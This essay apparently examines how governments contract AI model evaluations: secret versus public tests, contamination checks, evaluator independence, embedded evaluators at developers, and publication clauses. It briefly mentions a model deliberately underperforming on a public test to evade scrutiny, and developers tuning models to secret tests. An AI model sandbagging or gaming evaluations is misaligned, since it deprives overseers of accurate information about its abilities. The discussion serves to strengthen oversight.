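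Some bounties don't need secrecy. Turtayev and colleagues published a dataset of submissions to the Misalignment Bounty because they wanted examples that others could examine.

### What secrecy costs

If UK AISI reports that a new model scored 30% on a secret virology test, outsiders can't tell whether the questions covered dangerous skills, whether the answer key was right, or whether the institute had changed the test since the previous model. A wrong answer in the key could affect every result until somebody at the institute noticed it, whereas other researchers could find it within days if the test were public.

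Keeping tests secret could also create a legal problem for a regulator. The AI Act lets the Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must first share its preliminary findings and hear the provider's response. A company facing a fine would want to see the questions its model got wrong. If the Commission showed them, it could no longer rely on those questions to test the company's next model, but if it refused, a court might give the test less weight.

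Using a secret test also risks exposing it. An institute usually has to send its questions to a model on the developer's own servers, where the developer may be able to record them. If each run had a 5% chance of exposing the test, there would be about a 60% chance that it was still secret after ten runs and a 36% chance after twenty. The real risk depends on what the developer has agreed to and whether it keeps its word. An institute could reduce the risk by running a private test only on models that do worryingly well on a public one, but it would then miss a model that deliberately underperforms on the public test.

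A contractor can also take its knowledge to a developer without copying anything. Someone who has written 300 questions knows which skills the institute tests, how it scores them and what it leaves out. The special works clause doesn't stop them from using this knowledge, because it covers only recorded information. A European contract would do little more, since EMSA's conditions require a supplier to report other work that could affect its impartiality during the order, but don't stop it from working for a developer later.

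An institute could bar its suppliers from working for developers for a year. This would shrink an already small pool of specialists, since many depend on developers for income. The ban might also be hard to enforce against individuals, because California, where several of the largest developers are based, does not recognise most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

A better precaution would be to have two suppliers each write half of the questions without seeing the other half. If a developer hired one supplier's lead author and its next model did much better on that supplier's half than on the other, the institute would have a reason to investigate. This costs more than using one supplier, and both halves must be equally hard.

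### Can outsiders check a test without spoiling it?

The simplest compromise is to publish some questions and keep the rest secret. Outsiders can then judge the style, difficulty and scoring, and the institute can look for signs of contamination. Suppose it randomly assigns 100 questions to a public set and 200 to a private one, and a model scores 80% on the public questions and 65% on the private ones. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so the model has probably trained on the public questions or on something close to them. A five-point gap would be weak evidence with so few questions.

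The random assignment matters because if the institute published its best questions, outsiders would overestimate the quality of the rest, and the two scores would no longer be comparable. Even with a fair sample, outsiders can't tell which private answers are wrong. Developers also learn from the sample what kind of question to expect, so a model could improve on the private set without improving at the underlying skill.

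Delayed release allows a fuller check. The institute keeps the whole test secret while it is in use, then publishes it once models are too good for the test to be informative. If models' cyber skills keep improving at the recent rate, that could happen within a year. Under the new FAR text, a special works contract can set time limits on the supplier's use of the material, so CAISI could agree a date after which the authors may publish, which would make the work more attractive to academics.

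The institute could publish a cryptographic hash of the test on the first day, so that it could later show it hadn't altered the test. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and even a small change to the file produces a different code. When the institute released the questions, anyone could recalculate the hash and compare it with the published one. This is almost free, but it doesn't show whether the test was any good.

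Delayed release has two larger drawbacks. Outsiders may find a serious error only after a government has acted on the result. And some questions should never be released, because a good test of whether a model can help with a dangerous virus may contain dangerous information. A few vetted experts could check those questions under a confidentiality agreement. EMSA's conditions already let the agency share confidential material with other contractors who need it and accept the same duties. But the public would have to trust the experts, and any of them could leak the questions.

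NIST announced an agreement with OpenMined on secure computation, which could reduce the number of people who need to see a test. The most ambitious version would let a developer run a test on its model without reading the questions or giving the institute the model's weights.

Keeping both the test and the model secret is harder than hiding data from the person who analyses it. If an institute sends its test to a company as ordinary code, the model stays secret, but the company can read the test before running it. Protecting both requires encryption or secure hardware that neither side can look inside, which adds cost and can slow down a large model. Even then, a developer that could submit a hundred versions of a model and see each score could tune the model to the test without reading any of the questions, so the institute would have to limit the number of runs.

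Secure computation could also help outsiders check a test. A statistician could send code to the institute's server to count near-duplicate questions or recalculate the scores, and get back only the totals. But someone who understands virology has to read a virology question to tell whether its listed answer is right, so secure computation can supplement expert review but not replace it.

For most private tests, a random public sample, a hash on the first day and a fixed release date would provide a reasonable amount of outside checking at little cost. Hazardous tests need vetted reviewers instead of a release date. An institute should settle all this before it signs, because the usual terms vary a great deal:

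| Arrangement | Owner of new work | Government's right to use it | Who may publish the test | Can the government keep it secret? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US contract, general clause | Usually the contractor, if allowed to claim copyright | Unlimited, or a broad licence to copyrighted work | Both, with limits on copyrighted software | Only if the contract adds restrictions |
| US contract, special works clause | The government, if it requires the copyright | Unlimited | The government; the contractor needs permission | Yes |
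| US grant or cooperative agreement | Recipient | Licence for federal purposes | Both | Not by default |
| US prize | Entrant | None without written consent | Entrant | Only by agreement |
| CRADA | Usually whoever creates it | As agreed, with a licence to the partner's inventions | As agreed | Some information, for up to five years |
| EU service contract | EU | Full, plus a licence to older material | EU | Yes |
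| Horizon Europe grant | Recipient | Limited | Recipient, which must share results | Partly, for security reasons |
| UK short-form contract | Buyer | Full, plus a licence to older material | Buyer, and possibly the supplier | Yes, if the supplier has no right to reuse it |
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | Recipient | Open-source licence for software | Recipient, which must share results | Only with a written exception |
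| UK AISI bounty | Depends on the separate terms | Purchase or licence for scaffolds | Depends on the separate terms | Accepted tests go into a private repository |

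## How independent is an evaluator paid by government?

An evaluator can be too close to the developer whose model it tests, to the government that pays for the test, or to both. Government money usually reduces the developer's influence, because the developer no longer controls the evaluator's income, but it can increase the government's. A government could be embarrassed by a finding that a model it has just bought is dangerous, or that one it has just restricted is safe.

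The choice of instrument can therefore make an evaluator less dependent on developers but more dependent on government, or the reverse. Under NIST's ordering agreements, developers have no say in which supplier gets an order, but a supplier that wants another order has to keep NIST happy. A university with a grant is more independent of the government, but may be closer to industry. OpenAI, for example, supplied about a fifth of the Alignment Project's money. A bounty entrant who never expects to deal with the institute again has little reason to flatter it, but could easily work for a developer.

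### Taking the choice of auditor away from the company

The best evidence on independence from the party under test comes from pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state requires factories that could pollute heavily to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. Under that system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true share was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

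Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to the new system and left the rest under the old one. Each plant in the new system got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the readings soon afterwards. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

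Under the old system, about 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant complied with the limit. The new system cut this share by about 23 percentage points, or 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from using better auditors.

The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn the truth. If emissions followed a bell curve, a cut of that size would move a plant from the median to about the 42nd percentile of the old distribution. The heaviest polluters made the largest cuts.

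The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements. AI developers could pay into a pool, a government could draw an evaluator by lot from an approved list, and a second team could rerun a random tenth of the tasks on the same version of the model. The rerun would catch a false score, but it would be less useful for red-teaming, where a second team that finds more may only be more skilled.

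Gujarat's regulator also had legal power over the plants. The AI Act gives the European Commission similar power to appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model and to require access. CAISI relies mostly on developers' cooperation, so a company could object to an evaluator it did not like. The Gujarat system protected auditors from the plants but not from the regulator, which could have used its control of the pool to get low readings if it preferred them.

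### Evaluators who also work with developers

SecureBio, which works for both NIST and the Commission, also reviews Anthropic's risk reports. For a trial review that SecureBio published in July 2026, Anthropic supplied an unredacted report and 110 pages of extra material, and answered more than 70 questions. Anthropic also kept the right to veto or redact the review, according to a Japanese news report (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*).

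An evaluator can depend on a developer even if no money changes hands. Working inside the developer lets it learn things it cannot learn anywhere else, such as how a model behaved during training, and it might not be invited back after a harsh report. Government funding cannot replace that access unless the government can also compel developers to provide it.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. But Anthropic pays one of its evaluators, the consultancy Accenture, directly. It would prefer the money to come from a pooled fund or a government, but says neither source exists yet. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic aims to propose, by 15 December 2026, how governments could support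 embedded evaluators.

US procurement rules already cover organisational conflicts of interest. A firm that wrote CAISI's specification could slant it towards its own product, and one that saw rivals' confidential data under an earlier contract would have an unfair advantage in bidding. The more serious conflict for evaluation is "impaired objectivity", which arises when a contractor judges its own work or a client's. GAO has repeatedly found that an internal firewall does little to prevent this, because the whole firm has an interest in keeping the client. The agency can give the affected tests to another supplier, or a senior official can waive the rule in writing.

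American rules on conflicts of interest are looser for grants than for procurement contracts, so on this point a contract protects the public better. The grant rules require agencies to have a policy and recipients to disclose potential conflicts, but leave most of the detail to each agency.

The European Commission can reject a bidder whose other interests might harm its work on a contract, but it has not always checked for such conflicts carefully. In 2020 it hired BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, to study how banking rules should take account of environmental and social risks. BlackRock had investments that such rules could affect. The European Ombudsman concluded that the Commission should have examined the conflict more rigorously, but did not find maladministration, partly because the rules on conflicts of interest were so vague. The Commission now questions bidders more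 explicitly. Its *Call for tenders EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0095*, which sought chatbots to explain two EU laws, lists a declaration on "professional conflicting interest" among its annexes.

A rule excluding anyone who has worked with a developer would disqualify SecureBio, METR, Accenture and Apollo Research, a specialist in models that deceive their developers. It might also disqualify large consultancies. Deloitte, another of NIST's suppliers, announced in 2025 that it would give Anthropic's Claude to more than 470,000 staff. An institute that applied the rule strictly would be left mostly with people who had never had inside access to a leading developer's systems.

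This is a good argument against a blanket ban, but a much weaker one against excluding evaluators from particular jobs. Suppose there are four developers and six evaluators, each working with two of the developers. If no evaluator may test a client's model, each developer still has three evaluators available on average. An evaluator could also help its clients by judging their rivals harshly, so the institute would also need to publish a list of each evaluator's clients and have a second team repeat some of the work.

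Public funding would not remove an evaluator's non-financial ties to AI companies. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the independence rules for accountants. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. A government could fix this by giving evaluators a legal right of access.

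### Permission to publish

Governments can restrict an evaluator's speech mainly through two kinds of clause. A confidentiality clause lists information the evaluator must not disclose, such as test questions or a developer's trade secrets. A prior-approval clause requires the evaluator to get permission before publishing anything. Prior approval is far more dangerous to independence, because an official can block an unwelcome finding by not responding to the request.

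The special works clause, which US agencies can use to keep a test secret, requires a contractor to get the agency's approval before publishing. An agency that included it to protect 300 virology questions could also use it to block a report on how a model answered them. British government contracts commonly forbid suppliers to publicise their work without approval.

American courts have limited such clauses in research. In *Stanford v. Sullivan* (1991), Stanford University challenged a clause in a five-year, roughly $1.5 million contract from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for research on an artificial heart device. The clause required researchers to get a government official's approval before publishing or discussing preliminary results. NIH withdrew the award when Stanford refused to accept the clause.

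Judge Harold Greene ruled for Stanford. He treated the clause as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens, which American courts rarely allow. The government relied on *Rust v. Sullivan*, a Supreme Court ruling from the same year that let it stop federally funded family planning projects from giving advice on abortion. Greene replied that staff in those projects could still speak freely outside the projects, whereas the heart researchers could not discuss their results even on their own time. He also found the grounds for refusing permission too vague.

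This ruling gives only limited support to an evaluator that wants to publish, because it came from a single trial court, which other courts need not follow, and concerned university scientists doing research. A firm that agreed to write secret questions for CAISI would have a poor case for publishing them. It might have a better case for publishing its opinion that a model was unsafe, but it would have to pay legal fees to establish that right.

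In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a condition on grants by six votes to two. Congress had required organisations funded to fight HIV/AIDS abroad to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution, which some feared would make it harder to work with sex workers. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the government may decide what a programme pays for, but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside the programme.

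CAISI could therefore fund tests of cyber skills and refuse to fund work on misinformation, but it could not require a university to endorse the administration's AI policy as a condition of a grant. Foreign evaluators have less protection. When the same dispute returned in 2020, the Court held by five votes to three that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, even if they are affiliates of American ones.

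British researchers fought a similar restriction politically. In February 2016 the Cabinet Office announced a clause that would stop recipients from spending grant money on attempts to influence Parliament, government, political parties, legislation or regulation. The aim was to stop charities from using government grants to lobby the government. Read literally, the clause could also have applied to a university that used a grant to find a dangerous flaw and then told ministers to regulate it. After scientists protested, ministers promised exemptions for research funding, then paused the clause days before it was due to take effect.

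The standards that replaced it in December 2016 still forbid using a grant for paid lobbying or to petition for more money. But the guidance lets recipients give evidence to parliamentary committees and answer consultations on subjects relevant to the grant. This is a large improvement for evaluators, because a test result is not much use if its author can't explain it to legislators.

### How often funders suppress findings

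There seems to be no survey of AI evaluators about pressure from funders, so the nearest evidence comes from health research, where governments also pay for studies of their own policies. *'He who pays the piper calls the tune'* (McCrabb and colleagues, 2021) surveyed researchers from 208 published trials of ways to improve health behaviours such as diet, exercise and smoking. Of the 104 who replied, 18% reported at least one of seven kinds of attempted suppression by a funder. The most common, which 9% reported, was a funder's reluctance to see results published because it considered them unfavourable. Rates did not differ clearly between types of funder.

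Authors with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. If none of the 104 who didn't reply had experienced suppression, the rate would be about 9%. But the survey covered only published trials, so it missed every study that a funder had stopped completely.

*A survey of suppression of public health information by Australian governments* (Yazahmeidi and Holman, 2007) received replies from about 300 academics, a little under half of those approached. About 21% said they had experienced suppression in the previous five and a half years. Governments mostly did this by toning down, delaying or prohibiting publications, and respondents said the governments succeeded 87% of the time.

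One survey covered a single trial and the other several years of a career, so the similar rates are partly a coincidence. Both also rely on researchers' own accounts, and a funder might describe the same event as a request to correct an error. Still, suppression looks common enough that an evaluator should expect to encounter it at some point. An AI institute may have stronger motives to suppress findings than a health department, because its findings can affect national security and relations with very large companies.

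### What developers now allow

Developers have recently loosened their own terms. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. Under terms Anthropic announced in October, six METR staff get roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, with exceptions such as customer data and, normally, model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in predefined categories, and it decides what falls into those categories.

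OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access is narrower. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman pledged in September. The essay also suggests that Goodfire, whose main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers, is in effect doing contract work for the company.

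Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI. Their agreement covers information that employees share with evaluators in conversation, which government contracts usually ignore. Apollo can publish such information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

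Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out terms for a six-week project. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and approves the staff. Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. However, its full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes.

| Agreement | Can the developer stop the report? | What it can remove or exclude | What the evaluator may say about the limits |
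|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | No | Information in predefined categories | What access it had, and whether the redactions were justified |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Apollo plans two public reports | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions or a refusal to confirm affected its conclusions |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Transluce has editorial control | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | What access it requested, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

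Removing a veto does not guarantee a more informative report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that let Anthropic block it or cut any part of it. Anthropic cut nothing, although the review was critical. The review agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards.

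METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed two weeks later. METR had much more access this time, so there was more to redact. Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

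The October review also does not show that vetoes are harmless, since outsiders would not normally hear about a report that a developer had blocked. The real gain is that METR could tell readers how much was missing. METR had begun to do this earlier in the year in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four developers and stated that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers can decide how far to trust an evaluator that says it has seen evidence it cannot show them, but they cannot do so if the evaluator must also hide the fact that it made redactions.

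On this point an evaluator may now be freer inside Anthropic than under an American special works contract.

### The clause or the instrument?

For any single report, an evaluator's independence depends more on the specific clauses in its agreement than on the type of agreement. Stanford had a contract, while the HIV/AIDS organisations and the British charities had grants, and in each case the threat to independence came from a clause that officials could have left out. In its work with Anthropic, METR gained the right to publish without becoming a different kind of supplier.

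The choice of funding instrument matters mainly when nobody negotiates the terms on publication. A university with an ordinary grant can usually publish, while a contractor often needs permission. Evaluators that can't afford a lawyer will tend to get the default terms, so a grant is safer for them.

A government could protect an evaluator on contract just as well by stating in the contract that the evaluator may publish its conclusions without approval. The institute would have 30 days to request cuts, and only to remove hazardous details, personal data or a developer's trade secrets. If it did not reply in that time, publication would go ahead. An outside referee would settle disagreements, and the evaluator could say that it had cut something and whether that affected its conclusions. The test questions could stay secret.

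No clause of this kind can make a government hire the evaluator again. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a Kansas rubbish haulier claimed that a county had ended his contract because he criticised it. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment can protect contractors from such retaliation, but expressly left open whether it protects people who bid for new contracts. Even if it does, an evaluator that lost a bid would struggle to prove that it received low marks for quality because of a critical report it had written.

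The pressure on an evaluator depends on how much of its income is at stake. If a funder renews its support each year with probability r, the evaluator can expect r/(1 − r) further years of funding. If a critical report would cut r from 80% to 60%, the expected number of further years would fall from 4 to 1.5. An evaluator with an annual budget of £600,000, 80% of it from this funder, would lose £1.2 million on average. If the funder supplied only 20%, the average loss would be £300,000. The evaluator can estimate these losses itself, so it can be under pressure even if the funder makes no threat.

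Every instrument gives evaluators a reason to please the government. Grant-holders hope for renewal, suppliers under an ordering agreement hope for the next order, and regular bounty entrants learn what the judges like. A long contract with guaranteed work only postpones the problem, because evaluators often become more careful not to offend the government as the contract nears its end. Drawing evaluators by lot, as in Gujarat, works better because a critical report cannot affect the next draw. The government would still control who was on the list, so it should have to explain publicly why it removes anyone.
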